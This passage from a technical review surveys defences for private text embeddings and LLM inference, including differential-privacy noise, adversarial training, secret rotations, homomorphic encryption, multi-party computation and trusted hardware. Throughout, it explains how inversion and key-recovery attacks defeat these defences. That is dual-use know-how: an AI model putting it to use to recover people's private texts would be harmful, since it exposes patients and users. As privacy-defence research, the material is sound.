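The mechanism then adds random noise with an average absolute size of Δ/ε to every entry. Two embeddings of length 1 with 768 entries can differ by up to 2√768, or 55.4, summed across entries, so Δ is 55.4. For ε = 1, the noise on each entry has an average size of 55.4, about 1,500 times the typical entry of 0.036. Reducing the average noise to 0.01 would take an ε of about 5,500, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

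Rescaling doesn't help by itself. If the hospital divides each embedding by the sum of its entries' absolute values, the sensitivity falls to 2, but the typical entry shrinks to 0.0013 and the noise is still about 1,500 times as large. The relaxed definition needs less noise, but its standard mechanism still adds a noise vector with an average length of 768/ε, which is 77 for ε = 10, while the embedding has length 1. Unlike a general-purpose encoder, one trained for a single narrow task can do better by concentrating the answer in a few large entries.

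Lyu and colleagues seemed to avoid this problem. Their method, DPNR, rescales the 768 numbers that BERT produces for a text to lie between 0 and 1, then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each. Their classifier, which sorted blog posts into ten topics, was 96.7% accurate at ε = 0.05, compared with 97.1% without noise. The attacker's average accuracy at inferring bloggers' gender and age fell from 66% to 50%, slightly below the 53% from always guessing the most common answers.

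The guarantee stated by Lyu and colleagues put ε too low by a factor of 768. Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* that noise of size 1/ε is enough only if the whole representation can change by at most 1 in total. But each of its 768 numbers can change by 1, so the true ε was 38.4, not 0.05. Lyu and colleagues had also proved that deleting a random half of the words lowers ε from 1 to 0.62. After the correction, the same deletion lowers ε only from 768 to 767.3.

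The accuracy is hard to explain even with the corrected ε. At the reported ε of 0.05, the method adds noise with an average size of 20 to numbers between 0 and 1. Even if two equally likely texts had representations that differed by the maximum in every entry, an ideal classifier could tell them apart only about 75% of the time, so it could not reach the reported 96.7% on ten topics. Lyu and colleagues were surprised that accuracy did not depend on ε, and suggested that BERT's training makes it resistant to noise. But no classifier can recover information that the noise has removed, so the tests may have used less noise than the paper describes, and the results are weak evidence that strong noise preserves utility.

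Errors in calculating sensitivity were not unusual. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) examined ADePT, a system that rewrites text by passing it through a noisy representation. ADePT's true sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of entries in the representation, so at typical sizes it is roughly 6 to 32 times the reported value. A buyer comparing two products by their advertised ε should first check how each developer calculated the sensitivity.

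### Small Gaussian noise

Many proposals give up the formal guarantee and add just enough noise to stop known attacks. Morris and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack, vec2text, using ten rounds of correction on GTR-base embeddings of 32-token texts. They measured retrieval by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

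| Noise per entry (σ) | Retrieval quality | BLEU of recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text mistakenly describes the result for 0.001 as the result for 0.1.

Noise of 0.01 looks like an excellent tradeoff, since it reduced retrieval quality by 2% and the BLEU score by 87%. This is partly because the noise vector, though about 0.28 long, points in a random direction, so very little of it lies along the line between any two texts. Adding noise of 0.01 to both the query and the documents typically changes their similarity by only 0.014, so the ranking barely changes. Noise of 0.1 changes the similarity by about 0.3, which is enough to scramble the ranking.

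Noise affects Vec2text more because its corrector uses the difference between the stolen embedding and the embedding of its latest guess. If the service adds noise to every embedding it returns, both are noisy, and their difference contains noise with a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector ends up responding mainly to the noise.

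Morris and colleagues had trained their networks only on clean embeddings, and cautioned that training with noise might help the attack. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. Their attack, DAEI, puts a denoising network in front of vec2text. The attacker collects noisy embeddings of its own texts and never sees a clean one, so it can't train the denoiser by comparing its output with the right answer. Instead, it minimises a quantity known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate:

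‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

Here y is a noisy embedding with d entries and h(y) is the denoiser's output. The divergence, div h(y), measures how much each output entry changes when the matching input entry changes. Minimising the first term alone would lead the denoiser to copy its input. The second term penalises copying, because a copy includes the noise. For Gaussian noise, the average of this expression equals the average squared distance between h(y) and the clean embedding, even though the expression doesn't contain the clean embedding.

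The attacker has to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times. DAEI then trains vec2text's networks on the denoised embeddings and uses their errors to adjust the denoiser too. The table gives BLEU scores for texts cut to 32 tokens, with noise of 0.01 in the first three rows.

| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 8.5 |
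| Vec2text, trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| DAEI | 48.8 | 31.5 |
| Vec2text on clean embeddings, no defence | 62.5 | 43.9 |

On GTR-base, DAEI also reached a token F1 of 77%, compared with 87% without noise. It did equally well on medical exam questions, a kind of text it was not trained on, with a BLEU score of 48.7. Wang and colleagues report no exact-match rate, so it is unclear how many texts the attack recovered perfectly.

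A real attacker might do better than DAEI. GTR-base is public, so anyone who knows a service uses it can compute clean embeddings and train the denoiser on those. If the encoder is private, an attacker can still submit the same text many times and average the embeddings to remove most of the noise, unless the service returns the same noisy embedding each time. Averaging provides better training examples for the denoiser, but it doesn't remove noise from the stolen embeddings.

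The hospital could add more noise. When Wang and colleagues doubled it to 0.02 without retraining the attack, DAEI's BLEU score fell only to 39.7. They did not measure retrieval at that level, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. A level in between may stop DAEI and still allow useful search, but neither paper shows one.

### Learning where to put the noise

Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025) tried to add noise where it would interfere less with the embedding's intended use. In *TextCrafter*, a neural network computes a change to each embedding. The method removes the part of the change that lies along a second, learned direction, then scales the rest to a fixed length. In training, the network receives a higher reward if a separate classifier classifies the altered embedding as free of personal information and the embedding lies near the centre of a group of other embeddings.

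Tang and colleagues compared defences on four classification tasks, at settings where vec2text recovered almost nothing. Without a defence, accuracy was between 86% and 98.5%. It fell to between 63% and 73% with Gaussian noise of 0.1, and to between 74.5% and 79% with TextCrafter. TextCrafter therefore lowered accuracy less than Gaussian noise did, but still by about 12 to 23 percentage points. The Gaussian noise in this comparison was ten times the level that had nearly stopped vec2text in the earlier test.

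The paper's theoretical guarantees cover only the size and direction of the change, not what an attacker can learn. For example, adding the same vector to every embedding could satisfy the guarantee on size, but an attacker could undo it by subtracting that vector. Tang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't obtain the protecting network. But an attacker who can submit texts to the protected service doesn't need it, because they can train an inverter on those texts and the returned embeddings. The evaluation included only the standard vec2text attack, so it doesn't show how well TextCrafter resists an attack trained on its output.

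### Replacing words before encoding

A user can also randomise the text itself. Systems such as SanText and CusText replace each token with one drawn at random from a list of candidates, and favour candidates with similar meanings. In the standard version of this idea, called the exponential mechanism, the probability of replacing token x with token v is proportional to

exp(ε u(x, v) / 2Δu)

where u measures how similar the tokens are and Δu is the most that u can change when x changes. Suppose ε is 3, Δu is 1, and the only candidates for "arm" are "arm", "leg" and "tax", with similarities of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The system then keeps "arm" 50% of the time, writes "leg" 37% of the time and "tax" 13% of the time. With a whole vocabulary of 30,000 candidates, unrelated words would almost always win because there are so many of them. Practical systems therefore often loosen the mechanism. The guarantee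 also applies to each token separately, so for a five-token text, ε adds up to 15.

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) tested word replacement and several kinds of noise in split inference, where the user's device alters each token's hidden state before sending it to the server. On film reviews given to BERT, replacing words with SanText (ε = 3) lowered sentiment classification accuracy from 93% to 83%. Looking up the nearest known token still identified 60% of the original tokens, which suggests SanText had left more than half of them unchanged. The DeepInvert attack raised this to 78% by using the surrounding words to correct some of the replacements. With CusText, classification accuracy was 89%, but the attack recovered 91% of tokens.

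### An attacker who learns from intercepted states

An attacker can simulate a defence on its own text and train a network to undo it. However, the simulation may differ from the victim's system, especially if the victim uses a secret key. DeepInvert reduces this mismatch by also training on the victim's intercepted hidden states, even though the attacker doesn't know which tokens they represent.

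The attack makes two copies of an intercepted sequence, hiding a few positions in one and more in the other. A "teacher" network predicts the tokens from the first copy, and a "student" network learns to make similar predictions from the second. The student must therefore use the patterns that remain in the victim's data. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's, which keeps its predictions from changing too abruptly. The attack alternates this training with ordinary training on the attacker's own labelled examples.

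The largest improvement was against ObfusLM (2025), which secretly reorders the vocabulary and blends the vectors of similar tokens. DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of tokens from film reviews given to RoBERTa, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. In that test, it had been trained on the same hidden states it was inverting, but without their tokens. A server that stores what it receives could do the same. On prompts outside its training data, DeepInvert recovered 54.5% of tokens.

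The next table shows results for medical exam questions sent to two larger models. Answer quality is ROUGE-1, with 100 the highest possible score.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B: answer quality | Llama 3 8B: tokens recovered (%) | Qwen3.5-27B: answer quality | Qwen3.5-27B: tokens recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 99.9 | 96 | 99.9 |
| SanText, ε = 3 | 54 | 71 | 51 | 73 |
| ObfusLM, ε = 1 | 47 | 80 | 35 | 85 |
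| DPNR, ε = 15 | 73 | 95 | 4 | 33 |
| DP-Forward, ε = 15 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

None of the defences kept both the questions private and the answers useful. When an attack worked, it recovered sensitive tokens, such as drug names and test results, about as easily as other tokens. DPNR failed in opposite ways on the two models because it added the same noise to both. The average hidden-state entry was 6.5 times the size of the noise in Llama but only 1.5 times in Qwen, so Llama's entries were clear enough for both the model and the attacker to use, while Qwen's were too noisy for the model.

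DP-Forward (2023) limits the length of the whole block of hidden states before adding noise, so its guarantee covers more than single entries. It resisted the attack, but it and a similar method called CAPE both scored zero on a test that required labelling each name in a sentence. On sentiment classification, both could preserve accuracy while limiting token recovery. This fits the ceilings above, since a low ε lets through enough information for a yes-or-no answer but not for thousands of separate words. CAPE's guarantee is disputed. Maheshwari and colleagues find the same sensitivity error in it as in DPNR, while Huang and colleagues say it correctly limits the whole vector.

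### Successful attacks and large ε

Recovering 95% of tokens at ε = 15 does not disprove differential privacy. DPNR calculates ε for only one entry of a representation at a time. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so by Maheshwari and colleagues' correction, the real ε for a single token is about 61,000. Even a sound guarantee with ε = 15 would allow the attack, because it lets an observation multiply the odds of a guess by up to e¹⁵, or 3.3 million. A guess at a token chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 could then go from very unlikely to almost certain. Huang and colleagues describe their result as a reason to choose a smaller ε, not as an attack on differential privacy.

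A sound guarantee with a large ε still protects secrets that are hard enough to guess, such as a random 16-digit number. With ε = 15 for the whole message, even the best possible attack has about a 1 in 3 billion chance of finding the number. The patient's diagnosis has no such protection, because an attacker can guess it from a short list.

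## Training or transforming representations to hide private information

Random noise degrades all the information in an embedding, including what the hospital's partner needs. If the hospital knows which facts it wants to hide, it can train the encoder to leave them out, or process the finished embeddings to remove them. It can also scramble the embeddings with a secret transformation and apply the same transformation to every search query.

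### Training against a simulated attacker

Coavoux and colleagues changed the training of their small text classifiers so that the hidden state r(x) would keep what the classifier needs to predict the label y but lose the private facts z. Each of their three methods minimises a loss with two parts:

L = L_task + β L_privacy

The first part penalises wrong labels, and β sets the weight of the second.

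One method trains a simulated attacker alongside the main classifier. The simulated attacker learns to predict z from r(x), while the main classifier's privacy term is

L_privacy = −log P(¬z | r(x))

where ¬z is the opposite of the true private facts. This term is small when the simulated attacker confidently gives wrong answers. For a yes-or-no fact, however, an attacker who is always wrong knows as much as one who is always right. The method therefore depends on the simulated attacker continuing to learn from its mistakes.

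Another method replaces the simulated attacker with a text generator trained to reconstruct the whole text from r(x), one character at a time. The privacy term is minus the generator's loss, so poorer reconstruction lowers the main classifier's loss. This method doesn't need a list of private facts.

The remaining method, declustering, has no opponent. It picks a random second text x′ for each text x and uses

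L_privacy = (0.5 − s) ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖²

where s is the share of private facts that the two texts have in common. If the authors have the same gender and age group, s is 1, and the loss falls as their hidden states move apart. If they differ in both, s is 0, and the loss falls as the states move together. The paper defines s as the share of facts that differ, which would do the reverse of what it describes, so this is presumably a misprint.

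The table shows the change in task accuracy, then the change in the privacy score, in percentage points. For news, the privacy score is 100 minus the attacker's F1 score at detecting which of five people an article names. The reviews include the author's gender and age group as extra tokens.

| Texts | Simulated attacker | Simulated generator | Declustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish reviews | −0.2 / +4.4 | −0.1 / +6.0 | −0.3 / +7.6 |
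| French reviews | −0.8 / +0.7 | −1.4 / −6.4 | −1.5 / −18.2 |
| Blog posts | −0.8 / +3.4 | +1.1 / +0.9 | −0.2 / +1.2 |
| AG news | −14.5 / +14.5 | +0.2 / −7.8 | −2.5 / +8.6 |
| Deutsche Welle news | −5.7 / +21.7 | +5.9 / +13.1 | −5.4 / +18.4 |

Most of the changes for reviews and blogs are small. On the French reviews, however, declustering raised the attacker's average accuracy from 59% to 77%. On AG news, training against a simulated attacker reduced topic accuracy from 76.5% to 62%, not far above the 57.8% from always guessing the most common topic. Coavoux and colleagues suggest that the names in an article are strongly correlated with its topic, so removing information about the names also removes much of the information about the topic.

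The gain of 21.7 points on Deutsche Welle news brought the privacy score to 100, meaning the attacker's F1 score was zero. An attacker who never names anyone also scores zero, so the result doesn't prove that the representations no longer contained the names.

### Removing a keyword from finished embeddings

A hospital that uses a public encoder may prefer to leave it alone and alter its output. Pan and colleagues trained a network D that changes each embedding z to mislead a simulated attacker. The hospital doesn't know exactly how its partner will use the embeddings, so the method tries to preserve their usefulness by keeping them close to the originals. It minimises

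attacker's success + λ ‖D(z) − z‖

When the defence made keyword attacks no better than guessing, accuracy in assigning patients to departments fell from over 90% to around 25% for two of the eight encoders.

Their other method, subspace projection, removes a few directions from the embedding space. The hospital collects embeddings of sentences with and without a keyword such as "arm" and computes k directions u₁, …, u_k from them. It then subtracts each embedding's component along those directions:

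ẑ = z − Σᵢ (uᵢ·z) uᵢ

and rescales the result to length 1. For most encoders, removing 1% of the dimensions, or about eight out of 768, reduced the keyword attack to guessing. Department accuracy fell by about 15% from its original 95%, probably because the department often depends on the body part.

How the method chooses directions may add to the loss. Its formula finds the directions in which sentences vary most within each group, rather than the direction that separates sentences with "arm" from those without it. The directions it finds probably also help to distinguish one complaint from another.

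The hospital has to know which keyword the attacker will look for, because hiding "arm" does nothing to hide "cancer". Pan and colleagues also tested the projection only against their attacker that had no medical text, not against the far more accurate one that had some.

### Training an encoder to resist inversion

Song and Raghunathan built the defence into a general-purpose encoder. They kept the contrastive training that pulls neighbouring sentences together and added a simulated attacker A that predicts the words W(x) in a sentence from its embedding. The encoder is trained to minimise

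λ log P_A(W(x) | Φ(x)) − log P(x | neighbour)

while A is trained to predict the words as well as possible. To hide authorship instead, they replaced W(x) with the author.

The defence made inversion about 30% less successful and authorship inference about 80% less successful. A 30% reduction would lower an F1 score of 0.6 to about 0.42, so an attacker could still recover many of the words. Hiding authorship barely changed the scores on four sentence-classification tests, but hiding words lowered them, especially for the older of the two encoder designs. An encoder can represent what a sentence means without representing who wrote it, but the meaning depends heavily on the words. Song and Raghunathan ran these tests before decoders such as vec2text existed.

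### Retraining the attacker

If a simulated attacker fails to recover a private fact, the encoder may have removed the fact or only encoded it in a form that this attacker hasn't learned to decode. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested which had happened.

They trained small networks on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentioned another user. The private facts were the author's gender, age group and race, with race estimated from location and wording. Guessing would be right 50% of the time for each. They connected a simulated attacker to the encoder through a gradient-reversal layer, which passes the hidden state forward unchanged but multiplies the attacker's gradient by −λ on the way back. The encoder therefore learns to make the attacker's task harder.

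By the end of training, the simulated attacker was right about 50% of the time, so the private information appeared to be completely hidden. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets.

| Task and private fact | Task accuracy, without → with defence (%) | New attacker's accuracy, without → with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4 → 64.7 | 64.5 → 56.0 |
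| Mentions, race | 81.2 → 81.5 | 71.5 → 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5 → 75.6 | 60.1 → 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 74.7 → 72.5 | 59.4 → 57.3 |

The defence removed about half of the new attacker's advantage over guessing for race, but only about a fifth for gender and age. The attacker's accuracy in the first row rose from 56.0% on the encoder's training tweets to 59.7% on tweets the encoder hadn't seen. A developer who tests only on training texts may therefore underestimate the leak.

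Elazar and Goldberg also tried simulated attackers with up to 8,000 hidden units, gave the privacy term up to five times its usual weight, and trained against several attackers at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed all the private information. At higher weights, the main classifier did no better than guessing.

Coavoux and colleagues tested their defenses against a newly trained attacker, but it had the same design as the attacker they simulated during training. A more powerful design might have recovered more private information.

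### A learned projection

*Eguard*, a more recent defence, passes each embedding e through a 24-layer network that outputs a protected embedding e′ of the same length. In *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) say it aims to reduce the mutual information between e′ and the text (how much one reveals about the other) while preserving performance on chosen tasks. Mutual information is hard to compute for text, so they first convert the text into a vector with a separate network. Their printed formulas would increase the mutual information, but their description and results suggest that they meant to reduce it.

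A GPT-2 decoder recovered film-review sentences from T5 embeddings with a token F1 of 93.9% without the defence and 4.8% with it. The defence lowered sentiment accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Liu and colleagues also tested two attackers who could use the defence. One trained a decoder on protected embeddings and reached an F1 of about 6%. The other trained a network to turn protected embeddings back into the originals and recovered fewer than 8% of tokens.

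These are better tests than most defences have had, but the attack's scores are suspiciously low. When Chen and colleagues gave their decoder random vectors instead of embeddings, it still scored 12 on ROUGE-L for short English sentences, presumably by matching common words. ROUGE-L and F1 measure different things, and the texts were different, but an F1 of 5% may mean that the attack's training failed.

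Eguard's results on summarisation are harder to reconcile with its privacy claim. A decoder wrote summaries from protected T5 embeddings (ROUGE 38.3) almost as well as from unprotected ones (39.6), so the protected embeddings must still contain much of what the text was about. An attacker with example texts and summaries could train the same kind of decoder and use it to summarise a patient's note from its protected embedding, even if the exact wording were lost.

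Eguard also worked less well on embeddings from an encoder it hadn't been trained on, so the hospital would need to retrain it after changing encoders.

### Secret transformations

A secret transformation doesn't try to remove anything from an embedding. The hospital multiplies every embedding by a secret orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects the whole space, and does the same to each query. Similarities stay the same because

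(Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a·b

An ordinary inverter trained on unrotated embeddings then produces nonsense.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the secret is a rotation by 90 degrees. The database stores (0.6, 0.8) as (−0.8, 0.6). If an attacker learns which text this entry represents, they can compute (0.6, 0.8) with the public encoder, find the angle between the two vectors, and rotate every other vector back. With more dimensions, the attacker needs more pairs of text and stored vector, roughly one for each dimension of the rotated vectors.

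Any transformation that exactly preserves all similarities has this weakness, because it must be a rotation or reflection. In *SHARD*, Kurilenko (2026) confirmed this on a system that kept half of each embedding's dimensions and rotated them. After undoing the rotation, an attacker whose text collection included the protected texts matched 99.8% of paragraphs correctly.

Other transformations have similar problems:

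- **Scaling.** One defence multiplies all embeddings by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1.
- **Shuffling and linear mixing.** Chen and colleagues tested their few-shot attack, ALGEN, against shuffled dimensions and against a secret linear transformation called WET. On ada-002 embeddings, ROUGE-L fell only from 38 to 34 and 32. ALGEN fits a linear map from leaked pairs, and that map can absorb another linear map.
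- **A separate transformation for each group of users.** Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, attacked several such schemes on three encoders and recovered the original embeddings from a few hundred pairs.

Trans-RAG, one of the schemes that Nouyep and colleagues studied, also applies the non-linear function tanh(0.1x)/0.1 to every entry. This changes a typical entry of 0.036 by only about four parts in a million, so it has little effect on a linear attack.

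An attacker who finds the key may not need any pairs. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) applied a secret orthogonal transformation to 500 embeddings that a database had marked as deleted but still stored. Vec2text's reconstructions scored 7 on ROUGE-L. After the attacker read the matrix from the server's configuration and reversed it, the score was 21.5, about the same as without the defence. An attack might also work without pairs or the key, since Dar's mini-vec2vec found a rotation between two encoders' spaces using neither. Kurilenko did not test this kind of attack on the rotated system.

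### Many keys instead of one

SHARD, Kurilenko's own defence, limits how much an attacker can learn from each known pair. It splits an embedding into a short prefix u, which carries its broad subject, and a longer remainder r. It groups embeddings with similar prefixes into C cells and gives each cell its own secret orthogonal matrix H_c. The server stores u and H_c r. To compare a query with documents in a cell, the hospital applies that cell's matrix to the query's remainder, and the matrices cancel as before.

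With one cell, an attacker needed 32 known pairs to match at least 90% of the protected remainders to their originals. With 256 cells and pairs scattered among them, the attacker needed 8,192, which is still 32 per cell. An attacker interested only in patients with chest pain could therefore concentrate on the cells that contain them.

In a test of SHARD using vec2text on GTR embeddings, hiding the key lowered token F1 from 66.5% to 24.2%. A longer visible prefix and eight known pairs reversed much of that drop. Changing the keys also doesn't stop a thief from linking an old copy of the database to a new one, because the prefix and the length of the remainder stay the same. Matching on these linked at least 99.96% of the records that appeared in both copies. Kurilenko therefore presents SHARD as a way to limit damage rather than guarantee privacy.

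### Keeping search accurate

Coavoux and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and Song and Raghunathan measured utility by classification, so their results don't show whether nearest-neighbour search would still work. Several later defences were designed for search.

*Transform Before You Query* (2025) protects the query rather than the stored documents. The user encodes the query with a different encoder, then applies a learned transformation that maps the resulting embedding approximately into the server's embedding space. Vec2text's BLEU score fell from 52 to between 0.8 and 2.6. Transformations that fit the server's space more closely tended to make reconstruction easier.

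*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database* (2026) discusses CAPRISE, which perturbs embeddings at random and so changes their ranking.

| Defence | Effect on nearest-neighbour search |
|---|---|
| Secret rotation or shuffling | None, if queries get the same transformation |
| SHARD | None on the ranking of shortlisted documents, but the shortlist can miss relevant ones |
| Eguard | Finds the right question 96.7% to 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.9% to 99.1% without it |
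| *Transform Before You Query* | Recall among the first 300 results falls by about 1% |
| CAPRISE | A search must fetch 108 to 571 candidates to recover the true top ten reliably |

Eguard's figures come from a task it was trained to preserve, and a hospital's searches may be less predictable. Recall among 300 results is also a lenient measure for a doctor who reads only the first ten, because a relevant note can fall from 5th place to 250th without changing the score.

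## Encryption, secure hardware, access control and data protection law

Encryption leaves the numbers in an embedding intact but makes them unreadable without a key, so a thief who steals an encrypted database also needs the key to use it. But a provider has to decrypt the data before running an ordinary model or search on it, so encrypted storage and connections don't protect the hospital from the provider. To keep the data from the provider too, the hospital needs an outside machine that can compute on numbers its operator can't read.

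### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and the device decrypts the result. A toy version shows how a server can add two numbers it can't read. The device has a secret key, s = 7, and all arithmetic wraps round at 1,000. To encrypt a number m, the device picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

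b = m + e − a × s

The device decrypts by computing b + a × s, which gives m + e. Suppose it encrypts 200 with a = 123 and e = 1, which gives (123, 340), and 50 with a = 45 and e = 2, which gives (45, 737). The server adds the pairs and gets (168, 77). The device then computes 77 + 168 × 7 = 1,253, which wraps round to 253, the correct sum of 250 plus the two errors.

Anyone could guess a key this small. Real systems replace the single numbers with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients. Their security depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve ring learning with errors, the problem of recovering the message or the key from such pairs.

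The server can also multiply encrypted numbers, but only so many times in a row before it has to refresh the result in a slow operation called bootstrapping. Functions such as softmax need divisions and exponentials, so the server approximates them with polynomials.

The server receives only encrypted numbers, but it can still observe the size of the input, the number of generated tokens and the choice of model, according to *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The user doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or software to keep the prompt secret, but the encryption doesn't prove that the server computed the answer correctly.

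Most measurements cover only the first step, in which the model reads the prompt. Jayashankar and colleagues' system took 43 seconds for Llama-3-8B on eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors, compared with 0.02 seconds on one processor without encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5 seconds for a 128-token prompt on one H100, an older NVIDIA processor, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds on one H100. Its polynomial approximations barely affected the model's quality when run without encryption, raising perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79, but the paper leaves the encrypted model's perplexity blank.

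Writing an answer is much slower. In most systems, the user's device must decrypt the model's output after every token, choose the next token and send it back encrypted. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) moves this choice to the server, so the user can go offline. The server computes an encrypted list with a one for the chosen token and zeros for the rest, then multiplies it by the table of token vectors to get the vector for the next step without revealing the token.

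On GPT-2 small, the prompt step took 4,630 seconds and each generated token took 544 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take about 16 hours. Each token required 1,072 bootstraps of about 0.37 seconds, which accounted for nearly three quarters of the time per token.

Kanpak and Unat's security argument also requires the assumption that it is safe to publish the secret key encrypted under itself. The user must not send decrypted results back to the server, because a known attack can use them to recover the key.

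AI systems found weaknesses in other cryptography in late 2026. The weaknesses Google DeepMind announced in November concern old 1024-bit RSA keys. RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a different problem from ring learning with errors, so a weakness in one does not by itself weaken the other. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to their findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them affect homomorphic encryption.

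Searching embeddings takes far less computation than running a model, especially if the server encrypts only part of the search. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user sends a short, noisy code that the document owner uses to pick several hundred or a few thousand candidates. The owner then scores only those candidates against the user's encrypted query, and the user retrieves the best ones without revealing which they are. On 2.68 million passages, this added 0.38 seconds to a system that wrote 128-token answers. The owner still sees the noisy code and the list of candidates, so the method hides details of the query but not its general topic.

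### Splitting a computation between servers

Secure multi-party computation splits data into shares and gives one to each of several servers, so that a single share reveals nothing on its own. Suppose arithmetic wraps round at 100 and a hospital wants to hide the number 5. It sends a random number, such as 73, to one server and 32 to the other. The shares add up to 105, which wraps round to 5, but either share alone could belong to any number. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds its own shares of them.

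To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the servers need help from random numbers prepared in advance. They hold shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab. They reveal d = x − a and f = y − b to each other, which hides x and y because a and b are random, and then compute shares of

xy = c + d × b + f × a + d × f

Each multiplication uses up one set of random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages. Comparisons, which many parts of a language model need, take more computation and communication.

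A server sees its own shares, masked values such as d and f, and the size of the computation. The hospital has to trust the server operators not to pool their shares, because together they could read everything. Most systems also assume that the servers follow the agreed procedure. Renting the servers from competing companies makes collusion less likely, but a court order or a shared contractor could still bring the shares together.

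In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) ran GPT-2 on 128 tokens in 1.07 seconds and the larger GPT-Neo in 5.1 seconds. These times exclude preparing the one-time keys, which took up 12 GB for GPT-2 and 66 GB for GPT-Neo. BERT took 1.15 seconds in the laboratory but would take an estimated 9.9 seconds if the servers were far apart and connected over a wide-area network.

Larger models are much further from practical use. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems based on homomorphic encryption, split computation or both. The largest model that any of these systems has run with full protection has 13 billion parameters, a maximum unchanged since 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project that the fastest two-server method would take about two minutes per token,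 plus 20 minutes to deliver 1.4 TB of keys. They found only one pair of systems, out of 1,891, whose published results were directly comparable, so the speeds quoted here can't be used to rank the methods.

Search is again more practical. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) splits a document owner's embeddings between two servers and adds a 128-bit code for each document. The servers compare these codes with the query's code to choose candidates, which the user then ranks on their own device. A search took 0.21 to 2.97 seconds on collections of 383,000 to 5.4 million documents. Comparing full embeddings in the same way would take over nine minutes for a million documents. The servers can't read the documents, but they learn which ones were candidates, typically several hundred to two thousand. Over many searches, this weakly reveals which documents have similar subjects.

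### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor and its memory. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operator's software never receives. In a process called attestation, the hardware also produces a signed record of the program it loaded, which the hospital can check before sending any data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines Intel's trusted execution environment with NVIDIA's and encrypts the links between processors.

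The model runs on decrypted numbers inside the protected area, so it is almost as fast as usual. The operator sees encrypted memory and the size and timing of messages. The hospital has to trust the chip makers and the program running inside the protected area. Attestation shows which program that is, but someone still has to check that it doesn't save prompts or send them elsewhere. A provider can also undo the protection by moving the key-value cache to ordinary memory, as some systems do.

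Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor of this technology, measured a slowdown of 1.5% to 3% when serving the 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7 on B200 processors. Standard software slowed by 30% to 40% in some tests, mainly because each command sent to the graphics processor took at least 12 microseconds longer. Bundling many commands into one removed most of this delay.

Other measurements on the older H100 fall in between. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput fell by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B, as percentages of the slower, protected speed. Relative to unprotected speed, the losses were 15.0% and 17.5%.

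These speed tests do not show that the protection works. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware by observing which parts of memory a program uses, or how it affects components it shares with an attacker. Physical access gives an operator more options. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers placed an inexpensive device between a processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine appear protected. Trusted hardware therefore protects much better against a curious administrator than against a determined operator who can open the server.

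### Access control, deletion and local processing

Simpler measures cost much less than computing on encrypted data, but each protects against fewer attackers.

| Measure | Attacker it stops | Attacker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the stored database | Thief of a disk or backup who lacks the key | Host that decrypts embeddings to search them; thief with a valid login |
| Restricting who can read embeddings | Outsider, or employee without permission | Administrator; thief of an authorised account |
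| Limiting queries to the encoder | Attacker who must test many guesses on a private encoder | Attacker with a copy of the encoder or enough leaked pairs of texts and embeddings |
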